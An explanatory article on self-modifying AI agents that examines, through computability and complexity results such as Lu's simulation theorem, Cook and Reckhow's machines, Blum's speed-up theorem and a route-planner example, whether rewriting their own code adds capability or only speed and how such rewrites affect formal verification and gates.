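# Self-modifying AI agents: whether rewriting their own code adds capability or only speed, and what it does to verification

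## What self-modification is, and what the two questions ask

A self-modifying AI agent changes its own program, its parameters or the procedure by which it improves itself, and then runs with those changes. Working examples now exist because language models can write code. The model reads the source code of the agent it is part of and proposes an edit, and the agent continues running with the edit in place.

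Such an edit raises two questions. Does it let the agent do something it could not do before, or only work faster? If someone had proved something about the old code, for instance that it never deletes a user's files, does the proof still hold for the new code? The answers depend heavily on what "can do" and "proved" mean.

Both questions arise for a simple route planner that rewrites itself. At first, it finds the shortest round trip through a list of cities by trying every order. It then rewrites its code to use a better algorithm, which also finds a shortest round trip but does not have to try every order.

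### Programs as data

A machine can rewrite its program only if the program is stored somewhere the machine can write to. Colossus, the electronic machine that British codebreakers used from February 1944, could not do this because it had no internally stored program. Its operators changed the physical wiring with plugs and switches for each new task, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Modern History of Computing*.

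The alternative, which Alan Turing had described in 1936, was an abstract machine that reads and writes symbols in a limitless memory and stores its instructions as symbols in that same memory. Because these instructions are data, the machine can copy, erase or overwrite them like any other symbols.

The same idea yields the universal machine, a single machine that runs any program given to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* explains the construction. Turing writes another machine's rules in a fixed alphabet, in which state number 3 becomes DAAA, and then replaces the letters with digits, so that the whole program becomes one number. The universal machine's tape has two regions. The first holds the other machine's rules, and the second holds a running record of that machine's tape and state. At each step, the universal machine reads the latest entry in the record,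 finds the rule that applies, and writes the resulting tape and state as the next entry. With different rules in the first region, the same machine computes something else. An ordinary computer is a universal machine with finite memory, and the old and new versions of a self-modifying agent are two programs it can run.

In a February 1947 lecture, reprinted in *The Essential Turing* (Copeland, 2004), Turing proposed that a machine could learn from experience by altering its own instructions, but he immediately added that "this of course does not get us very far". Later in the lecture he warned against expecting a machine to build up many instruction tables (programs, in today's terms) on its own, since people too add little to the body of knowledge. It is easy to let a machine overwrite an instruction, but knowing what to replace it with is still hard.

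A program can alter its instructions during a run, or it can replace itself between runs. Take these two lines, with x starting at 0:

```
1  add 1 to x
2  change line 1 to "add 2 to x", then go to line 1
```

If line 2 edits the copy of the program in working memory, x goes 1, 3, 5, 7, because the instruction changes while the program is running. If line 2 edits the file on disk instead, the running copy doesn't change, and x goes 1, 2, 3, 4 until somebody restarts the program, after which x goes 2, 4, 6.

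An edit to the program's file is much easier to check than an edit in memory, because a checker can read the complete new text before the program restarts and runs it. An edit in memory takes effect without a pause for checking, unless the designer builds one in. A checker who examines the program only at the start has to reason about every text it might turn itself into.

Both forms occur in practice. The Linux kernel patches its own instructions at start-up to suit the processor it is running on. Among AI agents, according to the survey of earlier systems in *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), Gödel Agent replaces parts of its code while it runs, using patches that a language model writes. The Darwin Gödel Machine and SICA (Self-Improving Coding Agent) rewrite their code bases, and the new version then runs as a fresh program.

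### Four things an agent may change

Most of these agents have the same basic design. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a large language model plus a harness. The model, here called the base model, is a trained neural network. The harness is the code around it, which composes prompts, calls external tools, tracks the state of the task and loops through reasoning, acting and observing until the task is done.

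Training sets the agent's parameters, which are the numbers inside the base model, often many billions of them. When the parameters change, a reviewer has no edited line to read and sees only different numbers.

A change to the harness might be a reworded prompt, a new tool or a different rule for when to stop. A reviewer can read all of these, but can't easily predict how a reworded prompt will affect the model's answers.

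Source code means the whole program text, including code outside the harness, such as the script that trains the base model or the script that scores the agent's work. The route planner has source code but no base model.

The improver is the part of the agent that proposes changes to the agent. It may be a separate program or just a prompt telling the base model to look for faults in the harness. In the HyperAgents system, the improver can change too, and *HarnessX* (2026) describes the system as making the optimisation process itself adaptable.

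These categories overlap. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) keeps the base model frozen and lets the agent rewrite its harness. In that paper, the harness includes all the source code that runs the agent and notes on how the code has evolved. Other papers divide agents differently. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) divides them into model, context, tools and architecture, while *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) uses assets (memory, skills, tools and context), architecture and model. Neither has a top-level category for the improver. It deserves one here because a change to the improver affects every later change, so a reviewer who approves it is in a sense approving edits that nobody has written yet.

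The division hardly matters for the mathematics. The preprint *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) puts the solver, harness, memory, stored data, trainer, evaluator, improver and execution history into one description of the agent's state. The proofs need only that this description is finite, so that a universal machine can hold it and carry out each change to it.

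### Three senses of "capability"

Whether a change adds capability or only speed depends on which of three things "capability" means.

*Computable reach* is the set of problems an agent can solve given unlimited time and memory. A "problem" here is usually a whole family of cases, such as finding the shortest round trip through any finite list of cities. Single cases would make the notion trivial, since for any one list some program just prints the right answer.

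*Reach within a budget* is the set of problems an agent can solve within a stated limit of time, memory or money. Here single cases do matter, because a planner may finish on short lists and not on long ones. If $T_p(x)$ is the number of steps that program $p$ takes on case $x$, then its reach within a budget of $b$ steps is

$$R_b(p) = \{x : p \text{ answers } x \text{ correctly and } T_p(x) \le b\}.$$

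Raising $b$ can only enlarge this set. With no limit at all, it contains every case that $p$ ever gets right.

*Measured performance* is the agent's score on a given set of tasks under given conditions. It is the only one of the three that is observed directly. At best, it is a sample of the agent's reach within a budget, taken on the tasks the tester chose.

The result of the planner's rewrite differs under each measure of capability. Trying every order eventually finishes on any finite list, so the old planner could already solve everything the new one can, and the rewrite has not extended the planner's computable reach. With a fixed time limit per list, the new planner finishes some lists that the old one would not, so its reach within that budget has grown. The change in score depends on the test. Both versions get full marks on a test made only of short lists, so the rewrite appears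 worthless there, but the gain may look enormous on long lists with a time limit.

Lu gives an example that further distinguishes the first two senses. An agent has a slow but correct general method for a task. When idle, it works out the answers for inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on, and stores them in a table to look up later. The number of inputs it can answer quickly grows without limit, but the set of inputs it could eventually answer never changes. If the test questions are in the table, its score also rises, and a reader could not tell from the score alone whether the agent had found a better method or only stored the answers.

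A score can also stay flat for reasons largely unrelated to the agent's capability. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* notes that the harness of SICA, a coding agent, brought no gain over the raw base model on AIME 2024 (competition mathematics problems) or GPQA Diamond (hard science questions), with scores levelling off at about 76 per cent. These results do not show how SICA's rewrites affected its coding.

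Computable reach is a very broad measure. Lu's version counts every task that some program could settle with the resources available to the agent, even if the agent would never find that program. Lu proves that rewriting alone never enlarges this reach, but stresses that the result does not limit practical improvement. So "only speed", when the claim is about computable reach, can include the difference between getting an answer in hours and getting it after billions of years.

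### Specifications, proofs and gates

In the question about proofs, a *specification* is a precise statement of what a program must or must not do. The planner's specification could be that, for every finite list of cities, the output visits each city exactly once and returns to the start, and no other such trip is shorter. *Formal verification* is a mathematical proof, usually checked by machine, that a program meets its specification. The proof holds for every input the specification covers, including those nobody will ever try.

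Testing covers only the inputs tried, and a small example from Lu shows how little that can establish. Two rules each take a whole number written in binary. The first returns 1 when exactly one of the last two digits is 1, and 0 otherwise. The second returns the third digit from the end. Both return 0, 1 and 1 on the inputs 3, 5 and 6, so testing those three numbers cannot tell the rules apart, but they disagree on the input 1. More tests would have exposed the difference here, but only because the rules are simple enough for someone to know which tests are sufficient. Nobody knows this for arbitrary code in general.

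A *gate* is a procedure that accepts or rejects each proposed change. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026, preprint) defines this mathematically. Any agent, including its trained parameters, is a finite string of bits and therefore corresponds to a number $p$. A proposed successor is another number $q$. The gate is a function $V(p,q)$ that always finishes and returns 1 for "accept" or 0 for "reject". Regression test suites, automated reviewers and reward models (neural networks trained to score outputs) all fit this definition.

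A gate is *sound* for some property if it never accepts a change lacking that property, and *complete* if it never rejects a change having it. Either is easy to achieve alone. A gate that rejects every change is sound but prevents all self-modification, and one that accepts every change is complete but provides no protection.

The property has to be stated, and the two opening questions lead to different properties. Moser and colleagues study improvement, which requires the successor $q$ to score strictly higher than the present agent $p$, or $J(q) > J(p)$, where $J$ is the score people care about and may be impossible to compute. Meeting a specification depends on $q$ alone. If the planner replaces its search with a quick guess that is usually close to the shortest trip, the change is an improvement on a score that rewards fast, roughly right answers, but it violates the specification. Some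 gates require a proof even of improvement. In *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025), the agent makes a change only if it has a formal proof that the change immediately raises its utility, a rule in the tradition of Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine.

### Text and behaviour

Gates and proofs can concern a program's text or its behaviour, and people easily confuse the two. "The code contains no command that opens a network connection" is a property of the text and can be checked with a simple search. "The program never opens a network connection" is a property of its behaviour over every possible run. Neither property implies the other, because a program may contain the command on a line it never reaches, and a self-modifying program may lack the command now but write it into itself later.

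Formal verification reasons from a particular program text to a conclusion about behaviour. The planner's new algorithm shares hardly a line with the old one, so a proof that worked through the old lines no longer applies as it stands, even though the new planner may meet the same specification. Both planners can be correct even if they return different trips when several tie for shortest.

Moser and colleagues' general result requires the score $J$ to depend only on the function a program computes, meaning which output it gives for each input. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) defines an agent's utility in the same way. Under such a definition, making a program faster without changing any of its outputs is no improvement. Speed can count if the function's definition includes a time limit. Lu does this for language-model services by fixing a number of steps for each query and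 counting "no answer in time" as a possible output. A faster planner then computes a different function from a slower one, because it returns routes for some inputs on which the slower one times out.

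## Can the change make new problems computable?

Rewriting its own code cannot let an agent compute anything that ordinary programs cannot, provided that a computer both chooses and carries out the rewrite. A program that never changes can do the work of one that does. Reiter (1972), in *On Self-Modifying Programs*, treated this limit as too obvious to need a proof. An agent can still gain a great deal if it starts in a weak programming language or gets answers from outside.

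### A fixed program that runs a changing one

In the two-line program of the previous section, line 2 rewrites line 1 from "add 1 to x" to "add 2 to x". A fixed interpreter can run this program by keeping a table with three entries: the text of line 1, the text of line 2 and the value of x. It looks up the current line, carries it out and moves on. When it gets to line 2, it overwrites the first entry. The value of x goes 1, 3, 5, 7 as before, and the interpreter's own instructions never change.

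*Time Bounded Random Access Machines* (Cook and Reckhow, 1973) gives such an interpreter in full for an idealised computer. An array called MEMORY holds the self-modifying program and its data, and the interpreter fetches and executes instructions from it one at a time.

The same method works for an AI agent, but the table is much bigger. If the agent's improver replaces itself, the interpreter overwrites the improver's entry in the table and continues with the new text.

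Lu gives a version of this argument that also covers agents that consult something while they run. Let $A$ be a resource that answers yes-or-no questions about natural numbers. With suitable coding, it can stand for a database or a tool. A decision task is a set $D$ of natural numbers, and a program decides $D$ if it correctly answers, for every number, whether that number belongs to $D$. If some program that may put questions to $A$ decides $D$, then $D$ is computable relative to $A$, written $D \leq_T A$. The class of all such tasks is

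$$\mathcal{C}(A) = \{D : D \leq_T A\}.$$

This is computable reach relative to $A$. If $A$ is empty, it contains just the tasks that ordinary programs can decide.

The agent's run on an input $x$ is a sequence of states. A computable rule sets up the first state $s_0(x)$, and another rule $T^A$, computable with access to $A$, produces each next state:

$$s_{t+1}(x) = T^A(s_t(x)).$$

The state includes everything that can change. Suppose the agent halts on every input and correctly answers whether $x$ is in $D$. Then, by Lu's theorem, $D$ belongs to $\mathcal{C}(A)$. The proof uses one program that computes $s_0(x)$, applies $T^A$ until it reaches a final state, and returns the answer found there. This program never changes, queries only $A$, and decides $D$. It works however many revisions the agent makes, as long as every run ends.

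Lu's paper is a preprint, but that matters little here because the proof is Turing's universal machine argument with a resource added. Lu has also checked the simulation step in Lean, a program that verifies proofs, though some of the classical results around it remain unformalised.

One task outside $\mathcal{C}(A)$ is the halting problem relative to $A$. Given the number $e$ of a program with access to $A$, the task is to decide whether that program halts on input $e$. Suppose a program $h$ with access to $A$ could decide this. Then a program $d$ could run $h$ on its input, loop forever if $h$ outputs "halts", and halt if $h$ outputs "never halts". When $d$ receives its own number, it does the opposite of what $h$ outputs, so $h$'s output is wrong.

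By the simulation theorem, a self-modifying agent with access to the same $A$ cannot decide this task either. The agent may still settle the question for many particular programs, and each rewrite may add more, but no sequence of rewrites, whether by the agent itself or by a second improver, will make it right about all of them.

Calling a language model doesn't remove this limit. If the model generates text deterministically and stops after a fixed number of steps, a program that contains the model's parameters can compute every reply. Lu's theorem covers deterministic agents that give exact answers, so an endless supply of truly random bits would count as an additional resource.

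### Where the next program comes from

Even if every version of the agent is an ordinary program, the agent as a whole could solve an uncomputable problem if the rule that changes it is not computable. For any single number $x$, either the program that always prints 1 or the program that always prints 0 correctly answers whether $x$ is in $D$, even when $D$ is the halting problem. An agent that switched to the correct program before each question would never make a mistake, although each version would only print a constant. But the rule that chose between the two programs would have to decide the halting problem.

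This is why Lu requires the rule for the next state to be computable from $A$. In a real agent, the choice usually comes from the agent's code, a model or test results, all of which already belong to the state or the resource. If a person chooses the next version, their knowledge is a resource too. The simulation argument also covers a theorem prover that keeps adopting new axioms by a computable rule.

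An agent can eventually reach the right answer to more problems if it never has to declare an answer final. To guess whether a program halts, it can run the program for $t$ steps at stage $t$, showing 1 if the program has halted by then and 0 otherwise. If the program halts after a million steps, the agent shows 0 until stage one million and 1 from then on. If the program never halts, the agent keeps showing 0. The guess is eventually right in every case and changes at most once, but a user who sees a 0 can't tell whether it will later change to 1.

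Lu restates a classical theorem that the tasks an agent can settle in this eventual way are exactly those computable from the halting problem relative to $A$. The agent loses this advantage if it has a computable rule for stopping only when its answer is correct, because the agent and the rule together form an ordinary program. A practical rule, such as stopping when the score has not changed for several rounds, can't correctly decide every instance of the halting problem. Lu proves that no computable procedure can find, for every such sequence of guesses, a stage after which the guess will not change.

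### Growth inside a fixed reach

The agent in the previous section that stores its answers in a table decides the same set $D$ however long the table grows. It can keep filling the table only because it already has a correct method for deciding $D$. If $D$ were the halting problem, any method that gave only correct answers would eventually fail to decide some program.

Even if someone else supplied the missing entries, a finite table would not extend the computable reach in Lu's sense. An ordinary program can contain any finite table, so a solver that has only $A$ and the table decides a task already in $\mathcal{C}(A)$. The same applies to finite training data and to the finite list of parameters that training produces. Training can still be useful, since people might never have found that program without the data.

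### Starting from a weaker language

The simulation argument shows that some fixed program can compute whatever the self-modifying agent computes, but that program may need a richer language than the one the agent started with. On a sufficiently restricted machine, self-modification makes more problems solvable.

Calvin Elgot and Abraham Robinson proved in 1964 that, on certain machines, programs that may change the addresses in their own instructions are strictly more powerful than programs that may not. These machines keep their program in numbered memory registers, and each instruction involves only finitely many registers.

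Suppose a list of positive numbers sits in memory, one number to a register, starting at register 101 and ending with a 0. The task is to add them up. The instruction "add the number in register 101 to the total" names one register, so a fixed program with fifty such instructions can read at most fifty numbers. It fails on longer lists. A self-modifying program can manage with a single reading instruction:

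```
1  add the number in register 101 to the total
2  add 1 to the register number in line 1
3  unless the number just added was 0, go to line 1
```

Line 1 reads register 101, then 102, then 103, and so on to the end of the list.

The fixed program lacks indirect addressing, an instruction of the form "read the register whose number is in register 7". Cook and Reckhow point out that without it, programs must modify themselves to reach an unlimited number of registers. They prove that fixed programs with indirect addressing can recognise exactly the same sets as self-modifying programs without it. Self-modification therefore makes up for one missing instruction. A self-modifying program can imitate that instruction by copying the number from register 7 into the address part of its next instruction and then executing it.

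The gap also depends on how the machine receives its input. If the numbers come one at a time, a fixed program can pack them all into a single register, because registers in these idealised machines hold integers of any size.

Some weak languages can compute nothing new through rewriting alone. Reiter studied flowcharts made of unspecified operations and yes-or-no tests, with no built-in memory apart from the current position in the chart. He then allowed instructions to replace the operations in other instructions and to redirect jumps. Ordinary flowcharts can still do everything these self-modifying ones can. A self-modifying chart has a fixed number of instructions, each with finitely many possible contents, so it has only finitely many versions. An ordinary chart can contain a copy of every version and jump between the copies.

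The equivalence fails if the program can add new instructions without limit. In Reiter's example, the program repeatedly tests a condition q. Each time q holds, the program adds another copy of an operation A to itself, and when q fails, it runs all the copies and halts. In total, it runs A one more time than q held. No fixed flowchart of this kind can do that for every number, because it would have to count without limit.

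A very weak machine can become as powerful as a Turing machine if it can grow as it runs. A finite automaton reads its input once, and its only memory is which of finitely many states it is in. It can't check whether a string contains as many a's as b's. Rubinstein and Shutt (1995), in *Self-Modifying Finite Automata*, let each transition between states add or delete other transitions. They proved that these machines can accept any set of strings that a Turing machine can accept. To accept a set, a machine must output yes for exactly the strings in it, but it may run forever on others. The automaton represents the Turing machine's tape as a chain of transitions. As it passes along the chain, it builds a new one that represents the tape one step later.

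Their paper also shows that if there are only finitely many kinds of modification and each is computable, the automaton accepts nothing that a Turing machine could not. Without those restrictions it can accept any set of strings, but only because the modification rule can contain the answers. In the proof, membership in the set determines when the rule adds a transition into an accepting state. This works the same way as switching to the correct tiny program before each question.

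A coding agent that can already write and run programs in a general-purpose language such as Python would not be able to compute anything new with a richer language. An agent that can only choose from a fixed menu of prompts and settings could become able to compute more if its designers let it write code.

### Data, tools and teachers

Rewriting the route planner's code cannot supply the fact that a bridge closed this morning. That information has to come from outside, and Lu treats outside information separately from changes to code.

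Suppose an agent with resource $A$ gains access to another resource $E$. Lu writes $A \oplus E$ for a combined resource that answers questions addressed to either. By the simulation theorem, everything the agent then decides lies in $\mathcal{C}(A \oplus E)$. If $E is computable from $A$, the agent could already have worked out the same answers, so no new problems become computable. If $E$ is not computable from $A$, new problems become computable even if the code stays the same, since an agent that passes each question to $E$ and reports the reply now decides $E$.

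A reviewer who sees a new version solve new problems should therefore check whether the update also gave it a new source of answers. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, Lu counts the agent's code and its archive of variants as part of the state, and the model calls, code repositories and evaluation feedback as part of the resource. The model's parameters stay frozen, but the agent can still get new information from its environment.

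An agent can lack information it needs even when the task involves nothing uncomputable. In one of Lu's examples, a person privately chooses 0 or 1, and the agent has to return that number. If everything the agent can observe is the same in both cases, no amount of computation will guarantee the right answer. After a single truthful message about the choice, the agent can return the number forever without further help.

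Testing an agent on finitely many questions cannot establish that a resource has made new problems computable for it. Any finite list of correct answers also fits a computable set, the one containing only the numbers for which the answer was yes. Establishing that the resource adds computability requires a proof about it or some prior knowledge of what it could be.

### The argument from algorithmic complexity

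In *Complexity and Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) describes and rejects another argument, that an agent with no contact with the world cannot improve itself at all.

The argument uses Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that prints a given pattern. If a closed, deterministic agent starts in state $s_0$, anyone can reproduce its state after $t$ steps from $s_0$ and the number $t$. So, for some constant $c$,

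$$K(s_t) \leq K(s_0) + K(t) + c,$$

where $K$ stands for complexity. It takes only about 40 bits to specify a step number as large as a trillion, so the agent's complexity hardly rises however long it runs. There is also a theorem that a program can solve the halting problem for all programs up to a certain size only if that size is at most about the solver's own complexity. The argument concludes that an agent can't extend its mathematical ability without taking in complexity from outside.

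Yudkowsky accepts the mathematics but not the conclusion. The theorem sets an upper limit on what a program of a given complexity can do, and raising that limit need not make the program more capable. Adding random bits to an agent is a very efficient way to increase its complexity, but it doesn't improve the agent's mathematics. A program of low complexity can also have enormous ability. Yudkowsky imagines a 400-bit program that simulates a universe in which life evolves and eventually builds a civilisation spanning galaxies, so the program generates everything that civilisation learns.

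He did underrate small programs in one respect. He wrote that he would be shocked if any Turing machine with 500 states could solve the halting problem for all machines with up to 50 states, but such a machine exists. It contains a description of the 50-state machine that runs longest before halting, so it can count that machine's steps and then run any other machine for the same number. A machine still running after that will never halt. No general method can identify the longest-running machine, though, so an agent may have no way of finding the solver.

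The complexity argument assumes a closed agent, but real agents read documents, run experiments and talk to people. Yudkowsky agrees, but doubts that this adds much mathematical ability in principle. A closed agent with unlimited memory could generate every possible sensory experience up to some length, along with its own reaction to each. If reading a particular proof would convince it, it could have found that proof without observing anything. Observation does give the agent knowledge of which world it is in, such as whether the bridge is open.

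The exception would be a source of answers that no program could compute, which Yudkowsky imagines as a light in the sky that flashes solutions to the halting problem. He argues that an agent could benefit only if it already trusted the light, because it could not confirm the answers itself. This may be slightly too strong, since the agent could use the light to find proofs and then check them. Successful checks would be good evidence that the light's answers were better than guesses, though no finite number of them would show that the light is always right.

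A reply in the online discussion *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* challenges an earlier step in the argument, where it is unclear whose complexity is meant. A universal program has a fixed complexity, but it can run programs of any complexity if someone supplies them as data. The complexity of an agent's code therefore does not limit the complexity of the agent together with what it has learned. The closed-system argument still implies a limit, but a very distant one. Yudkowsky concedes that a self-improving mind without input should never be able to work out how long the longest-running halting Turing machine with 100 states runs.

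### Whether a mind can improve without limit

The results so far concern what some program could do, but an agent may never find that program. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, asks whether there is a level of ability at which a learner can go on improving itself indefinitely. He calls this universality, by analogy with Turing's universal machine, but it is a different property, because an agent that can run any program given to it may still be very bad at coming up with better ones.

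A frozen copy of an old agent may therefore solve far fewer problems than its successor, even with unlimited time. This is consistent with Lu's theorem, which applies to the old agent together with all the rewrites it goes on to make. If the agent made those rewrites without outside help, then the old agent, when allowed to rewrite itself, could already solve any problem its successor can.

Hall distinguishes universality from speed. He calculates that ten years after the first human-level AI, the same software on hardware of the same cost would run 1,000 times faster than a person and could read a book in a second. But if there is a limit to what the software can learn, faster hardware only lets it reach that limit sooner.

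One argument against universality comes from animals. Chimpanzees learn, but Hall doubts they would ever build a chimpanzee-level AI, however long they had. Early AI programs also stalled, including Douglas Lenat's learning programs AM and Eurisko, which Hall considers the closest anyone had come. A more general reason to expect stalling is that any learner needs a bias towards some kinds of hypothesis, and a stronger bias makes learning faster but narrower.

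Hall still concludes that universality is possible, mainly because of the scientific community. Individual scientists have limited memory, die, and get stuck in their ways, but he sees no upper limit on what science as a whole can learn. If people can build one machine with human-level intelligence, they can build many and have them work as a community. He suggests that an average individual may fall just short of universality, and that self-improvement would need a community of machines as capable as research scientists.

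This evidence is weaker than a proof, because a few centuries of progress without an apparent ceiling don't show that there is none. Scientists also learn from experiments, so some of their progress comes from new information rather than better thinking. Hall's expectations about software have also held up poorly. He predicted that early human-level AIs would be secretaries and truck drivers rather than programmers, but language models now write code.

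His answer to the problem of bias is more directly useful for judging a self-modifying agent. A single scientist with the wrong bias may never notice it, but a community contains people with different biases, some of which will suit the problem. An agent that can change its improver could similarly search through biases, but it would still need a way to recognise a better bias. If its test shares the old improver's bias, it may reject the change that would have let it make progress.

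## How much speed can a change add, and when does speed count as capability?

A program that alters its instructions while it runs can be faster than the best fixed program by at most a constant factor, but the speedup from switching to a better algorithm has no such limit. A better algorithm lets a route planner find the shortest trip through 31 cities in about 34 minutes, whereas trying every order would take more than $10^{17}$ years. Such a speedup counts as capability if someone needs the answer sooner than the slower method could provide it.

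### Altering instructions during a run

A fixed interpreter can run any self-modifying program, but it loses time by looking up each instruction in a table before carrying it out. Cook and Reckhow proved that this slows the program by at most a constant factor. They compared two idealised computers, one with a fixed program and one that keeps its program in memory and can overwrite it. For any time limit $T(n)$ of at least $n$ steps, where $n$ is the length of the input, the fixed-program machine can recognise a set of strings in time $O(T(n))$ exactly when the stored-program machine can (Theorem 1). Here $O(T(n))$ means at most some constant times $T(n)$.

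The proof translates programs in both directions. To run a self-modifying program, the interpreter first copies the program into its table, which takes a fixed amount of time. Each instruction then takes time proportional to what it would have taken on the original machine. In the other direction, each instruction of a fixed program becomes at most six instructions on the stored-program machine.

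The result holds whether every instruction takes one unit of time or instructions on longer numbers take longer. A self-modifying program can write instructions with enormous addresses, so the stored-program machine's running time must also depend on the length of those addresses.

The same paper proves that some problems have a minimum running time. For example, if each instruction takes one unit of time, there is a set of strings that some program recognises in time $O(n^2)$ but no fixed program recognises in time $O(n^{1.9})$. By Theorem 1, no self-modifying program can recognise it in time $O(n^{1.9})$ either.

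Self-modification can still be necessary for the best possible speed, within the constant factor. Juris Hartmanis proved in 1971 that there are arbitrarily hard-to-compute functions whose optimal programs must modify themselves. Those programs cannot be sped up even by a constant factor on his stored-program machine, which Cook and Reckhow describe as essentially theirs with indirect addressing and a charge of one unit per instruction. A fixed program for the same function is therefore slower, but only by a constant factor.

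### Copying a block of memory

Mehlhorn, Paul and Uhrig (1992), in *k versus k+1 Index Registers and Modifiable versus Non-modifiable Programs*, proved a gap of this kind for an ordinary task, copying a block of $N$ words to one or more other places in memory. The simplest case has one target block and a processor with four registers, only one of which, the index register, can supply a memory address. An instruction may add a constant to that address, but the constant is part of the program's text, and the programmer doesn't know where the blocks will be.

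A fixed program therefore has to keep moving the index register between the blocks. A straightforward one loads two words from the source, moves the index register to the target, stores both words and moves the register back. This takes six steps for two words, or three per word, not counting the steps that check for the end of the block.

The self-modifying program begins by reading the two starting addresses and writing them into its own instructions as constants. The index register then only has to hold the position within the block, which is the same for source and target:

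```
load the word at (source start + position)
store it at (target start + position), and add 1 to position
```

The program writes itself 400 copies of this pair. After running all 400, it spends three steps checking whether it has finished. The copying takes

$$2 + \frac{3}{400} = 2.0075$$

steps per word, plus the set-up at the beginning.

Any fixed program for this processor, however clever, needs at least

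$$2 + \frac{1}{8 \cdot 4^2} \approx 2.0078$$

steps per word on some large enough problems. To prove this, Mehlhorn and colleagues cut the run into stretches of 13 steps and count every step that is not the first load of a source word or its first store in the target. Suppose a stretch contains no such extra step. The index register can't get from one block to the other in that time, so the stretch consists entirely of loads or entirely of stores. Thirteen stores are impossible, because the four registers hold at most four words to store. Thirteen loads would overwrite some words before the program had stored them, and it would need extra steps later to get them back. Extra steps are therefore unavoidable, and counting them gives the bound.

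The proven gap is about 0.0003 steps per word, or one part in 6,400. The set-up takes at least 800 steps, because the program writes 800 instructions, so the guaranteed saving exceeds the set-up only on blocks of more than 2.56 million words. The theorem applies to blocks whose length is 400 times the number of bits in a memory word, so a block that long requires 6,400-bit words, a hundred times longer than those on a 64-bit computer. The real gap may be much larger, because the best fixed program may be no faster than the straightforward one, which takes three steps per word.

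The proof also assumes that a load or store affects the processor in a very limited way. This rules out instructions such as one that loads a word and adds it to a register in a single step. Mehlhorn and colleagues call their result "still quite weak" for this reason, and they left the general case open. A second index register would help more than self-modification does, because a fixed program would then need only 2.005 steps per word and almost no set-up.

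### Replacing the algorithm

The route planner gains far more by changing its method. When it tries every order, it might test a route from city A through B and C to D, and later one from A through C and B to D. Both routes cover the same cities and end at D, so the best way to finish the trip is the same for both, and the planner needs to store only the shorter one.

The better algorithm keeps a table with one entry for each pairing of a set of visited cities with a possible last city. The entry is the length of the shortest route that starts at A, visits exactly that set and ends at that city. The planner fills in the small sets first and extends them one city at a time. UC Irvine's lecture *Exact TSP algorithm* cites 1962 papers by Richard Bellman and by Michael Held and Richard Karp as the original references.

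With $n$ cities there are $2^n$ sets and $n$ possible last cities, so the table takes about $n \cdot 2^n$ words of memory. Each entry requires comparing up to $n$ routes, so filling the table takes about $n^2 \cdot 2^n$ steps. DryRun's *Travelling Salesperson (DP / Held-Karp)*, a programming tutorial, gives the same growth rates. Trying every order takes about $n!$ steps ($1 \times 2 \times 3 \times \dots \times n$) but very little memory.

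Suppose the planner has one hour on a processor that carries out a billion steps a second, which allows $3.6 \times 10^{12}$ steps. The old method can handle 15 cities, because $15!$ is about $1.3 \times 10^{12}$, but 16 cities would take $2.1 \times 10^{13}$ steps. The new method needs about $2.1 \times 10^{12}$ steps for 31 cities and $4.4 \times 10^{12}$ for 32, so it can handle at most 31.

| Budget | Trying every order | Using the table |
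|---|---|---|
| One hour | 15 cities | 31 cities |
| One hour, processor twice as fast | 15 cities | 32 cities |
| One hour, memory for a billion words | 15 cities | 25 cities |

Doubling the processor's speed doesn't let the old planner handle even one more city in an hour, because that would take a processor almost six times faster. Handling 31 cities in an hour would take one about $2 \times 10^{21}$ times faster.

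Memory limits the new planner, though it never limited the old one. A billion words of memory can hold the table for 25 cities but not for 26. The planner needs only about 21 seconds of its hour to handle 25 cities, so time isn't the limit, and a faster processor would not let it handle a longer list.

By these counts, the new method takes more steps than the old one for seven cities or fewer. The counts leave out constant factors, which would affect both methods' running times in a real program. According to the UC Irvine lecture, practical methods with no guaranteed time limit can be faster still.

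The rewrite leaves the planner's computable reach unchanged, but its reach within an hour now includes lists of 16 to 31 cities.

### How far a speed-up can go

For some problems there is no best algorithm at all. Manuel Blum proved this in 1967, and *Favorite Theorems* (2005), a blog post on the history of complexity theory, gives a short statement of his speed-up theorem. As before, $T_p(x)$ is the number of steps that program $p$ takes on input $x$. Choose any computable function $r$, however fast it grows. Then there is a problem such that, for every program $p$ that solves it, another program $q$ also solves it and

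$$r(T_q(x)) \leq T_p(x)$$

for all but finitely many inputs $x$. If $r(t) = 2^t$, then on an input where $p$ takes $2^{1000}$ steps, $q$ takes at most 1,000, apart from the exceptions. Since the theorem applies to $q$ as well, some third program is exponentially faster than $q$, and the sequence never ends. The theorem also holds for memory.

Blum's speedup theorem offers a self-modifying agent much less than the endless improvement it seems to imply, partly because it covers only certain problems, which mathematicians construct specially to have no optimal program. Van Emde Boas (1975), in *Ten Years of Speedup*, cites sorting as a problem that does have an optimal program, if one ignores constant factors. He thinks the specially constructed problems are highly unlikely to correspond to any interesting mathematical theory.

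An agent would also have to find the faster program. Blum later proved that if $r$ grows fast enough, no computable procedure can take an arbitrary correct program for such a problem and return one that is faster by the promised amount. An infinite list of ever faster programs doesn't solve this, because a single program could run more and more of its members side by side and give the first answer that any of them produced. No program on the list would be faster than this one by the promised amount, although by Blum's theorem some program outside the list is.

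The faster program might be useless in practice even if someone gave it to the agent. It may be faster only on enormous inputs, and van Emde Boas gives the example of a program that becomes faster only beyond $10^{1000}$. Storing the early answers in a table avoids the slow start, but nobody can predict how large that table must be. For a stronger form of speed-up, some problems have no computable formula that limits the faster program's size based on the old program's size.

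Other improvements are easy to find and still never run out. Van Emde Boas gives an example he learned from Hartmanis. Each question is the text of a program followed by arbitrary padding. The right answer is "yes" if that program, given this same question, uses more than a certain amount of memory or answers "no".

Suppose $y$ is a correct program for these questions, and someone asks it one that begins with its own text. If $y$ answered "yes" or "no" within the memory limit, the right answer would be the opposite. Since $y$ is correct, it must exceed the limit on every such question, and the right answer to all of them is "yes". An agent running $y$ can therefore add a line to itself that immediately answers "yes" to any question beginning with the text of $y$.

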